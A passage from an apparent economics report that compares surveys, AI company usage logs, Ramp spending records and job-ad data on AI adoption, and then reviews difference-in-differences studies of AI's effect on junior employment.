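The share of workers who say they use AI depends partly on the recall period, meaning how far back the survey asks them to think. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that in November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their job, but only 35.2% had done so in the previous week. Both rates had grown by about a third over the year. A shorter recall period would therefore lower measured adoption, but probably wouldn't turn a rise into a fall.

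The surveys also end at different times. Hartley's results run to December 2025, five months before the latest figures from the other two. But Allen notes that use of AI at work in the Real-Time Population Survey grew fastest between August and November 2025, so the surveys' results differ even for the period they all cover.

The most likely remaining explanations are changes in who answered or in the questionnaire. Suppose 60% of graduates and 30% of other workers use AI. If graduates make up half the respondents in one round and 40% in the next, measured adoption falls from 45% to 42% even though nobody has stopped using AI. Weighting can correct for education, but not for traits the researchers don't measure, such as enthusiasm for new technology.

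Bick and colleagues found that the share of workers using AI at work rose by 9.7 percentage points in the year to November 2025. Random error is unlikely to explain this growth, because they surveyed roughly 3,500 workers in each round, which gives a margin of error of about two points. Gallup's larger survey also found an increase, so the rise is more credible than the fall.

The three surveys found similar shares of daily users among people who use AI at work: 33% in Hartley's December survey, according to Allen, and about 29% in both Gallup's data and the Real-Time Population Survey.

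### The Census Bureau's survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main government source on AI use by firms. The Census Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks. About 20,000 businesses typically answered in each two-week round in late 2025, according to Allen. The bureau publishes new results every other Thursday.

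In September 2023, the bureau first asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% then to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). In November 2025, the bureau changed the question to cover use "in any of its business functions", and the share answering yes jumped to about 18%.

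The jump coincided with a change in the survey question, so it doesn't show that adoption nearly doubled in a few weeks. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write marketing emails could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen finds that the new wording raised reported adoption by 159% in manufacturing, compared with 47% in professional services, where firms often sell writing and analysis.

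Under the US Census Bureau's reworded question, AI adoption rose from 17.3% of businesses in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey of 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The chart plots responses to the reworded question as a separate line. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau has "fallen foul" of an executive order on "super intelligence", so the wording of the newest question is worth checking before extending the series.

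Large businesses use AI more than small ones. Willison's chart of data released on 22 October, which averages six surveys, shows that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Reported use at large businesses has risen steadily since the new series began, although an earlier chart from Apollo Global Management appeared to show it slowing in 2025.

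### Counting firms and counting workers

Different measures of AI adoption can give different rates for the same economy. If 10 firms with 500 workers each use AI and 90 firms with 10 workers each do not, only 10% of firms have adopted AI, but they employ 5,000 of the 5,900 workers, or 85%. If 40% of the workers at those 10 firms use AI themselves, then 2,000 of the 5,900 workers do, or 34%.

In the United States, businesses with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of employment, according to Allen. The Census Bureau's sample roughly follows the distribution of firms, so its headline rate of AI use mostly reflects small businesses.

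The Atlanta Fed, which runs the American part of the executive survey, instead weights firms by employment. Yotzov and colleagues describe the November 2025 result as 78% of US firms, but Allen identifies it as employment-weighted, which means that firms using AI employ about 78% of the workforce. Counting each surveyed firm equally gives 69%, but large firms are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

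Allen thinks the difference in samples and units is probably the biggest reason the Census rate was only 18%. But weighting the Census answers by employment leaves most of the gap. A Census working paper puts the weighted rate at 32% for late 2025 and early 2026, according to *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion. The 32% figure is plausible, since a rough check with Willison's October rates and Allen's employment shares gives about 35%.

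Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census rate and the executives' rate. Differences between the survey questions may explain much of the rest. The executives could tick any of several technologies, including ordinary machine learning and robotics, and their question had no two-week limit. The Census question was also originally meant to measure substantial use in production, and Allen suggests some respondents may still understand it that way. Senior executives may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

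The weighted Census rate is hard to reconcile with the worker surveys too. By that rate, firms using AI employ only 32% of the workforce, yet 41% of workers report using generative AI for their jobs. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same people, because the business survey excludes government employees. But many workers probably use AI that their firm's respondent doesn't know about or doesn't consider worth reporting.

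The worker surveys are a better guide than either business survey to how many workers use AI. The Census survey is best for tracking how many firms adopt AI, as long as its question stays the same.

### Which tasks people use AI for

The paper by Bick and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis released in August 2026, goes beyond counting users. They asked 13,920 workers for their occupation, then showed each one the ten most important tasks for that occupation in the O\*NET database. The workers selected the tasks they did, and those who used generative AI selected the tasks it regularly helped with. A task's adoption rate is then:

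adoption rate = workers who use generative AI for the task ÷ workers who do the task

The results combine four quarterly survey rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. Reading documents for technical information had the highest rate of generative AI use, at 61%, followed by preparing research reports. No worker in the sample used generative AI for driving trucks or preparing patient treatment areas.

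Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers use generative AI. But under 3% of tasks have an adoption rate above 50%, and none exceeds 70%.

AI adoption can be much higher for an occupation than for any of its tasks. Suppose ten analysts all write reports and clean data. If four use AI only to write reports and four others use it only to clean data, the occupation's adoption rate is 80%, but each task's rate is only 40%. This is how 79% of software developers could be using generative AI even though no single task comes close to universal adoption.

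People who do the same work also differ greatly in how much they use AI. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, because some people use AI for much of their work and others for almost none. Age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference between workers.

Bick and colleagues think learning is one reason. Users who started at least six months earlier use AI for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, though this may be because enthusiasts started sooner. To separate learning from enthusiasm, the researchers also predicted each worker's AI use from how often other people use AI for the same tasks. A 10-point rise in AI use for a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points for a given task. This suggests that experience carries over from one task to another, so adoption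 could deepen even if AI models stopped improving. However, the researchers assume that keen AI users don't seek out jobs with tasks that suit AI.

#### How well exposure predicts adoption

The exposure scores behind the job trackers predict adoption moderately well. The correlation with occupations' adoption rates depends on how much credit the scores of Eloundou and colleagues give to tasks that need added software:

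| Credit for tasks that need added software | Correlation with adoption | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 4.5% |
| Half (β, which the trackers use) | 0.63 | 40% |
| Full | 0.70 | 50% |

The adoption data suggest that giving some credit was right, and that full credit would have predicted adoption slightly better.

The scores are much less useful for predicting what an individual worker does. Occupation alone explains under 18% of the differences between workers, and the full-credit score explains about 8%.

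Predictions of generative AI use based on exposure are least accurate for clerical jobs. The predicted share of receptionists using it is 54%, but only 8% do. Adoption is also far below the prediction among medical secretaries, bank tellers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills, follow fixed procedures or handle confidential data that they can't put into a chatbot. Chief executives and information security analysts use AI more than predicted, perhaps because they have more freedom to decide how they work.

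#### Why chat logs give different results

The survey and AI companies' chat logs differ widely on which tasks people use AI for. Across 332 task groups, the correlation between the survey's distribution of AI use and that in the chat logs is 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Microsoft Copilot.

A task's share of chats depends on how many people do it, what share of them use AI for it and how many chats each user has. Suppose 1,000 people write letters and 10% of them use AI for it, with 20 chats each. Another 100 people design experiments and 80% of them use AI for it, with five chats each. The logs would contain 2,000 chats about letters and 400 about experiments, although the adoption rate is eight times as high for experiments.

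Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from how companies classify chats. Logs usually don't include the user's occupation, so a lawyer's request to improve a contract may look like ordinary editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task.

This is a problem for job trackers that use records of Claude use to measure how much different occupations use AI. Bick and colleagues cite the canaries paper as an example and think such measures are probably inaccurate. Their own survey also has limits, because it covers at most ten tasks per person and doesn't distinguish between using AI for a task all day and using it occasionally. The survey is better for measuring how many people use AI for a task, but chat logs can show more about how they use it.

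### Where and when to look for effects on jobs

Adoption data can show whether AI use was common enough, in the right jobs and at the right time, to have plausibly changed employment.

Google economists argue that young software engineers' employment fell too early for AI to be the main cause, and the Census Bureau's first survey result gives this some support. In September 2023, after almost half of the decline, only 3.7% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services. But that narrow question probably missed a lot of office use. Bick and colleagues didn't start asking about AI until August 2024, so their survey can't show how much the Census question missed.

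The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31% in November 2024 to 45% in May 2026, but the payroll gap did not start to widen faster. It should have if AI's effect on young people's employment depended mainly on the number of users. AI could still be responsible for the gap if employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or if early users had the largest effect.

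The payroll gap also appears in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is one of the best arguments that remote work doesn't explain the whole gap. But only 18% of tellers and 8% of receptionists use generative AI, compared with 79% of software developers, so it is less obvious that AI explains the gap in those jobs.

However, AI may be replacing workers even where few of them report using it. If a company's chatbot answers most customer calls, the remaining representatives may never use AI themselves. As a system takes over more of a job, fewer workers are left to report using it.

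High adoption doesn't show that jobs have disappeared. Two insurers could have the same share of employees using AI, while one handles more claims with the same staff and the other stops replacing people who leave.

### What executives say about jobs

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect. To calculate an average, the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% of employment and a large one as 7.5%. The average effect was close to zero, with reductions of 0.09% in the United States and 0.14% in Britain.

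The Census Bureau got a similar result between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Tabarrok, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. These percentages probably refer only to firms that use AI, because when the bureau first asked, 5.4% of the answers reported an increase or a decrease, while about 5% of businesses used AI.

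Executives' survey answers are good evidence against large job losses at existing firms, but they don't rule out the employment gap in the payroll records. A firm with 500 employees and the same mix of workers as the Stanford sample would have about 37 early-career workers, 21 of them in the more exposed occupations. An 11% decline in that group over three and a half years would mean about two fewer young employees. An executive could easily miss that or attribute it to something else.

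Executives in the winter survey expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, reducing employment by an average of 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues equate this to about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 across the four countries. American executives expected a 1.2% reduction at their own firms, while American employees in a separate survey expected a 0.5% increase. The average depends heavily on the value chosen for large effects, since the 8% of firms that expected a large cut contribute 0.6 percentage points to the reduction.

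Among British executives who expected cuts, those who said how they would make them expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which matches the mechanism in the American payroll records. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found that companies expected small net declines in employment. Larger companies tended to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones tended to expect to add technical positions.

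By summer 2026, the executives in the seven-country survey expected AI to have little net effect on employment over the next three years. The survey had added three countries since winter, which may explain part of the change. More than 40% of the firms still expected AI to raise or lower their employment, but the expected increases and reductions roughly canceled out. If those forecasts are right, many workers could still lose jobs at some firms while others gain them elsewhere.

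## Records held by companies: AI usage, spending and job advertisements

Company records are an alternative to surveys. AI companies have logs of what people do with their products, Ramp has the receipts of businesses that pay for AI, and job boards have the ads that employers post. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and its statistics help advertise what it sells.

### How Anthropic labels a conversation

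The Anthropic Economic Index analyzes a sample of conversations with Claude. For the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, its website for the public, and from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude then answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymized transcript, and Anthropic publishes only the totals.

One classification matches each conversation to the task it resembles in the O\*NET database. A request to fix a faulty program falls under "modifying software to correct errors", the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 6% of conversations. The task links the conversation to the occupations that do it.

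Claude also sorts each conversation into one of five types of interaction:

| Type | What the user does | Anthropic's category |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes to the result | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Complementary |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Complementary |
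| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Complementary |

The second and third types differ only slightly. In an example from the June 2026 report, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which counts as automation (Anthropic, 2026). If the user had rewritten the opening before asking for another draft, the exchange might well have counted as complementary.

None of these steps shows what the user's job is, or whether the user has one. In the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) put 15% of Claude.ai conversations under education and library work, and explained that most of this was help with coursework and with preparing teaching materials. A student who asks for help with algebra therefore adds to the total for teachers. By February 2026, an increase in questions about sports results and the weather had helped lower the average hourly wage that Anthropic attaches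 to Claude's tasks from $49.30 to $47.90.

### Six reports and a changing automation share

Anthropic has published six reports in the series:

| Published | Conversations from | Automation share, Claude.ai | Complementary share, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| March 2025 | Early 2025 | – | – |
| 15 September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
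| 15 January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| 24 March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | – | Slightly higher |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | – | – |

Some papers date the index by publication and others by the month of the conversations, so "the January data" could mean the conversations from January 2025, which Anthropic published that February, or the January 2026 report, which covers November 2025. A reference to March 2026 is also ambiguous, because Anthropic published both the fifth report and its separate measure of observed exposure that month.

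The reports have no fixed schedule. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic still listed the index's last update as 26 June, so the index's newest data were older than those of the Canaries Dashboard or California's tracker.

Automation overtook complementary usage in August 2025, but the order had reversed three months later. The August change had looked like a sign that people were learning to hand over more of their work. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as a memory that lasts between conversations, had then encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, whose share had risen from 41% to 45% in a year. Three samples that differ by four to eight points are weak evidence of a trend, and the complementary share rose again in February 2026.

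Before June 2026 each sample also covered only seven days, so events that week could affect the result. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on their winter break. The June report replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, which showed that conversations about taxes were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

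In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of API use, which is mostly business traffic, was automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. A company that connects Claude to its billing system usually wants the system to run without someone typing. The automated share of API use then fell sharply by February 2026. One possible reason is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which had come to account for much of the sampled traffic. It splits a programming job into many small calls, and the index labels each of them as a separate task.

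### New customers and new products

A change in who uses Claude can be mistaken for a change in how people work. Suppose Claude.ai has 100 conversations, 40 about programming and 60 about other things. People automate tasks in 60% of the programming conversations and 35% of the others, so the overall automation share is 45%. If half the programming conversations then move to the API, the share on Claude.ai falls to about 41%, although nobody has changed how much they delegate.

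Anthropic reported that, in early 2026, programming was moving from Claude.ai to the API while a wave of sign-ups brought in more casual users. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations. Work's share stayed at about 46% because coursework fell by as much as personal use rose.

The shift towards complementary usage in November 2025 is harder to explain this way, because it appeared across many kinds of tasks. But the mix of users could also have changed within each kind of task. In the March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to delegate whole tasks. An influx of new users could therefore raise the automation share even if each person delegated less as they gained experience.

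Measures of AI use also depend on which products a tracker covers. Claude conversations that produce a blog post or article have a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chat or Cowork, an agent for office work, but the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. If a writer switched from chat to Claude Code, a tracker that follows only chat would record one fewer conversation and miss the increase in automation.

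### A task isn't a job

The June report includes a survey of about 9,700 users, whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers apparently use Claude mostly for tasks classified under other occupations.

According to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), OpenAI studied more than 800,000 work messages from American business users. After excluding generic tasks such as writing emails, OpenAI found that about 44% of the occupation-specific requests involved tasks that usually belong to a profession other than the user's.

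When a shop owner asks ChatGPT to write an advertisement, a marketing agency may have lost a customer, or the shop may have gained an advertisement it would never have paid for. An index based on tasks puts the request under marketing in both cases. Such an index is a reasonable guide to what kinds of work AI can reach but a poor guide to who is using AI at work. This helps explain why the tasks workers reported using AI for in Bick and colleagues' survey match the chat logs only weakly.

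### OpenAI's two series

OpenAI Signals, which began in February 2026, covers how people use ChatGPT. In the launch document, OpenAI (2026) promised quarterly updates. It also said that, to protect privacy, it classifies messages with software, adds random noise to the statistics, and leaves out declared minors and people who have opted out of having their data used for training. The latest update of OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), on 26 October, covers messages up to September.

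OpenAI sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing", such as editing or programming, at work as outside it. "Doing" describes what the user wants, while Anthropic's categories describe how the user and the model divide the work, so "doing" is not the same as automation usage. For example, if someone edits a contract with ChatGPT over 20 messages, all of them count as "doing", but Anthropic would probably call the conversation complementary.

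The main series covers only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it misses the work that companies have organized most thoroughly around AI. This makes the falling share of work messages easy to misread. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article about OpenAI's 2025 study, reports that non-work messages rose from about half of the total in June 2024 to roughly 73% by July 2025. Work messages still more than tripled over that time, but other messages grew about eightfold.

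Work use can also drop out of the data because it succeeds. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) notes that people who used their own accounts for work often persuaded their employers to buy enterprise accounts, where their messages are no longer counted. OpenAI said in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Codex was probably drawing technical work away in the same way.

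OpenAI's second series covers its business customers. *Enterprise signals* reports that in June 2026 Codex produced 64% of the output tokens (small pieces of text) that Codex and ChatGPT generated. The share of tasks done by agents could be much smaller. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT 100 questions and each answer takes 500 tokens, the answers total 50,000 tokens. A single Codex job that uses 90,000 tokens would then account for 64% of the lawyer's 140,000 tokens.

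In the same report, OpenAI warns of a widening gap between "frontier" firms, the top 10% by tokens per active user, and typical ones. The ratio between the two rose from 2.6 in January to 8.3 in June. But OpenAI re-ranks its customers every month, so the top firms in June may not be the same as in January. A few companies that start running long agent jobs can widen the gap without any firm steadily pulling ahead. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to publish this comparison, because it sells the products that would help a firm catch up and offers enterprise customers their own benchmark.

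It finds that early-career employees use AI the most within these companies. The payroll records show that the number of early-career workers has fallen in exposed occupations. Both can be true, because the logs include only the young people who were hired.

### Microsoft's estimate for whole countries

Microsoft estimates each quarter the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. In the first quarter of 2026, the share was 17.8% worldwide and 31.3% in the United States, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, it rose to 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the United States, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on Microsoft's 21 September report.

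Microsoft estimates these adoption rates by scaling up anonymized usage data from its own platforms to each country's population, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The estimates are less certain where Microsoft has little data, as in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

The scaling may also be a problem in the United States. Bick and colleagues' survey found that 62% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026, almost twice Microsoft's figure. The age ranges differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap. Either many people in the paid survey panel are unusually keen on AI, or Microsoft's adjustments miss many people who use it on devices that Microsoft can't observe. Microsoft concedes in *Global AI adoption in 2025* that its measure is imperfect, but calls it the strongest available for comparing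 countries. That may be right, but the measure doesn't separate work from other uses, so it is of little use for studying jobs.

### Ramp's receipts

The Ramp AI Index counts American businesses that pay for AI. Ramp (2025) introduced it in April 2025 and publishes it monthly. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, and uses models to extract merchant names and individual items from customers' receipts and invoices. A business counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product. Taken literally, this rule would count a firm with an annual subscription in only one month a year, unless Ramp spreads the payment over the other months.

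In September 2026, 55.9% of more than 85,000 businesses on Ramp paid for AI, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Ramp (2026). TechInformed reports a rate of 56% for July, so the rate hardly changed between July and September.

In June, Ramp announced its redesigned index in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which describes the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". Even among Ramp's own customers, the share would take more than three and a half years to reach 100% at the past year's pace. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most firms in the wider economy use AI either not very intensively or not at all.

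#### Who is in the sample

The many technology firms among Ramp's customers raise its adoption rate. In September, 79.9% of its customers in the information sector paid for AI, compared with 33.0% in accommodation and food, the lowest rate of the seven sectors Ramp lists. Reweighting the industries to match the whole economy would lower Ramp's headline rate, but not to the Census Bureau's average of 24.6% for all businesses, because even the lowest sector rate is higher than that. The rate for small businesses on Ramp is 50.0%, about twice the Census figure.

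Ramp's customers must therefore be unusual within their industries too. A restaurant that manages its spending through new financial software is probably more open to other new software than a typical restaurant.

Ramp thinks its results probably underestimate adoption, because businesses can use free AI tools and employees can do company work through personal accounts, neither of which shows up in company spending. This is a good reason to think that more than 55.9% of Ramp's customers use AI, but not that more than 55.9% of American businesses do. Ramp's argument that unclear survey questions lead to underreporting has better support, since the Census rate jumped when the bureau asked about AI in any business function.

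JPMorganChase has a similar record for small businesses, and points out that such records also miss AI features inside other software. If an accounting program adds an AI assistant at no extra charge, the customer's bill doesn't change. JPMorganChase also separates adopters, which have ever paid for AI, from users, which paid in a given period. If 30 of 100 firms have ever paid and 18 still do, the adopter rate is 30% and the user rate is 18%. Only the user rate can fall, and Ramp's headline figure is a user rate.

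#### How much firms spend

Ramp's spending figures are more informative than its adoption rate. Among firms that pay for AI, the median firm spends $15.70 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1% spends $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. At $25 a month per subscription, $15.70 per employee would cover about six in ten employees. A firm could also have that average if one programmer ran up a large bill and nobody else used AI.

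Spending is also a poor measure of how fast usage is growing, because prices change. In the four weeks to 23 October, Ramp customers that use its tool for tracking AI bills spent 8.9% more on tokens but bought 37.1% more of them. Ramp sells that tool, so it benefits when finance managers worry about AI bills. Its researchers have also used the spending records to study hiring, which requires data beyond what the index contains.

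### Job ads and online profiles

Job ads can show a change in employers' plans before it affects payrolls. The job site Indeed, which sells advertising to employers, publishes an index of the job postings on its site, with the level on 1 February 2020 set to 100. It also tracks how many postings mention AI. Lightcast collects ads from many websites and sells the data to researchers and businesses.

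These ads provide two kinds of AI statistics. One is the number of ads in occupations with high AI exposure, which might fall if AI replaces workers. The other is the share of ads that mention AI, which might rise if employers want people who can use it. Neither directly measures AI's effect on jobs. An ad can mention AI because the job involves it, because the company is promoting its AI products, or because the employer asks applicants not to use a chatbot for their cover letters.

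LinkedIn and Revelio Labs use online profiles instead. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, calculates a hiring rate from members who add a new employer to their profile. Revelio, which sells workforce data, estimates employment from profiles. Unlike job ads, profiles can show people moving from one job to the next. But office workers are much more likely than cleaners to have a profile, and people update them late, so early estimates miss some departures that appear later as revisions.

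A job ad also records only an employer's intention to hire, and AI may be making ads a less reliable sign of that intention. The economists Emma Wiles and John Horton warn that AI tools can lead employers to post jobs they are less intent on filling. Writing a good ad used to take some effort, which discouraged employers who had only a vague idea of hiring someone. Now that a tool can draft the ad in seconds, those employers can easily post one to see who applies.

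For example, suppose 100 ads in an occupation normally lead to 60 hires. An AI drafting tool then prompts employers who are less serious about hiring to post 20 more ads, which lead to only two hires. Ads rise by 20%, but hires rise by about 3%. A researcher who uses ads to measure demand for workers would overestimate its growth.

This affects the argument over interest rates. The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet found that ads for junior jobs in exposed occupations stabilized sooner than ads for senior ones, which seems to be evidence against AI as the cause of young people's difficulties. But if employers in these occupations were also the quickest to use AI to write their ads, the number of junior ads could have stayed steady while junior hiring kept falling. There's no direct evidence that this happened, and ads began to decline before such tools were common. Still, ads from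 2024 onwards are weaker evidence about hiring than ads from 2019.

### One company's logs inside other trackers

California's tracker and the Canaries Dashboard both use Claude conversations to sort occupations, so they share the limits of Anthropic's logs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on one AI company's data for automation usage when they link it to weaker employment among young people, although their employment figures come from thousands of firms.

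Their main usage data are from the March 2025 release, and Anthropic didn't publish an analysis of API traffic until that September. The measure therefore covers what people did on Claude.ai and leaves out systems that businesses built to run without a person. In customer service, for example, Anthropic finds many automated tasks such as billing support in its API traffic, and a company that automates its help desk this way might not appear in the Claude.ai data.

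Sampling error is less of a concern than mislabeling. Even an occupation with 0.05% of all usage would have 500 conversations in a sample of 1 million, enough to estimate its automation share to within about four percentage points. If Claude mislabels conversations at random, the correlation with employment should look weaker than it is. But if it mistakes students or hobbyists for workers mainly in certain occupations, the error could bias the correlation in either direction.

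Programmers are also heavily overrepresented among Claude's users, which complicates the finding. People in computer and mathematical occupations make up about 30% of Anthropic's survey respondents, compared with 4% of American workers. The correlation so far is based only on ADP's clients and Claude's users. Similar results from ChatGPT or Copilot logs would make it more convincing, provided that OpenAI and Microsoft labeled automation in the same way.

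### Nobody records the reason

None of these sources shows whether an employer hired or dismissed anyone because of AI. Anthropic's logs may contain 10,000 automated replies to customers, but not the number of people who used to write them. Ramp's receipts show that a firm bought AI, but not whether it changed its staffing as a result. An employer may take down a job ad because it found someone, ran out of money or gave the work to AI, and it doesn't have to say which.

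Anthropic has tried to fill this gap with a survey of Claude users. In June, 10% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as a reason. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. Users who automated more were more optimistic about their own pay and prospects. Employment is weaker in occupations with more automation usage, but the two findings are compatible because most of the users surveyed have jobs, and the survey doesn't include a count of the applicants their employers never hired.

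Interviews with employers address AI's effect on jobs more directly. Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, as the payroll records also show for young people in exposed jobs. The agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small and consists of Anthropic's own customers describing events as they saw them. Interviews also can't establish how many people a company would have hired without AI.

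## Comparing employers that adopt AI with those that do not

Researchers can estimate how many people a company would have hired without AI by looking at similar companies that didn't adopt it. Three teams have done this, tracking employment at both groups of companies from before ChatGPT's release. Their studies come closer than the trackers to isolating AI's effect on employment because they use evidence of what employers did with AI, rather than scores for what AI could do in an occupation. One team found no effect on junior jobs, another found a loss, and the third found a gain at the firms that spent the most on AI.

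### Difference-in-differences

All three teams use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a group of firms that adopted AI went from 200 junior employees in 2022 to 180 in 2025, while a group of similar firms without AI went from 100 to 96. Junior employment fell by 10% at the adopters and by 4% at the other firms. The estimated effect of adoption is the difference between those two changes, a fall of 6 percentage points, or 12 of the original 200 jobs.

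The method measures each group against its own past, so it doesn't matter that one group started out twice as large, or that there was a recession, if it hit both groups equally. But the method does assume parallel trends, meaning that without AI the adopters would also have lost 4% of their junior jobs. Researchers can't observe this directly. They can only check whether junior employment followed the same trend in both groups before adoption. If the adopters were already losing junior staff faster in 2020 and 2021, the 6-point difference may have nothing to do with AI.

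A comparison that leaves out the years before AI adoption can be misleading. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that Danish workers who used AI chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. But the chatbot users already earned more before chatbots arrived. After accounting for that, the two economists found no effect on pay and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

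### Three ways to spot an adopter

Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, drew 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. They linked the responses to monthly government records of jobs, hours and pay. They count a workplace as an adopter if its workers say the employer encourages chatbot use, and about 43% of workplaces meet that definition.

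*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses job ads to identify firms that have adopted AI. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", a person whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. The researchers flagged ads that contained AI keywords, then used a language model to identify those for integrator jobs. They tracked employment with online résumés from Revelio Labs, which cover about 65 million workers. In the May 2026 revision, 10,433 firms had adopted AI by March 2025. They made up 3.7% of the firms in the sample but had about 16% of the jobs.

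Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked the payment records behind the Ramp AI Index to Revelio's résumés for 21,559 Ramp customers. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and 26% of the firms met that threshold. They then ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months. The top third, which they call high-intensity adopters, spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month, and the other adopters averaged $2.78.

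The same firm could be an adopter in one study and part of the comparison group in another. For example, a law firm might urge everyone to use a chatbot and pay $500 a month for subscriptions, but never advertise for an AI specialist. It would count as an adopter by the Danish definition and by Ramp's, but Hosseini and Lichtinger would class it as a non-adopter.

### What happened to junior jobs

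| Study | Country and end of data | Junior jobs at adopters, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | No detectable change in their share of employment |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | United States, early 2025 | About −9% after six quarters |
| Kharazian and colleagues, high-intensity adopters | United States, February 2026 | +12.0% on average over two years |
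| Kharazian and colleagues, other adopters | United States, February 2026 | −1.7%, not statistically significant |

#### Denmark

The Danish economists found the same age pattern as the Stanford researchers, with early-career employment falling in several exposed occupations. But employment did no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even where employers had bought a company chatbot and trained people to use it.

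Humlum and Vestergaard's best estimate of the effect of encouraging chatbots on the early-career share of employment is close to zero and fairly precise. At most, the share fell by a third of a percentage point more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged them, this could lower the overall early-career share by at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The overall share actually fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption explains at most a "small fraction" of the decline, although 0.14 is almost a quarter of 0.6.

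Employers appear to be reorganizing work instead of cutting it. About 85% of chatbot users who save time say they spend some of it on other tasks. AI has also created new tasks for some workers, such as checking its output or, for many teachers, detecting homework that a chatbot wrote.

#### American firms that advertised for AI integrators

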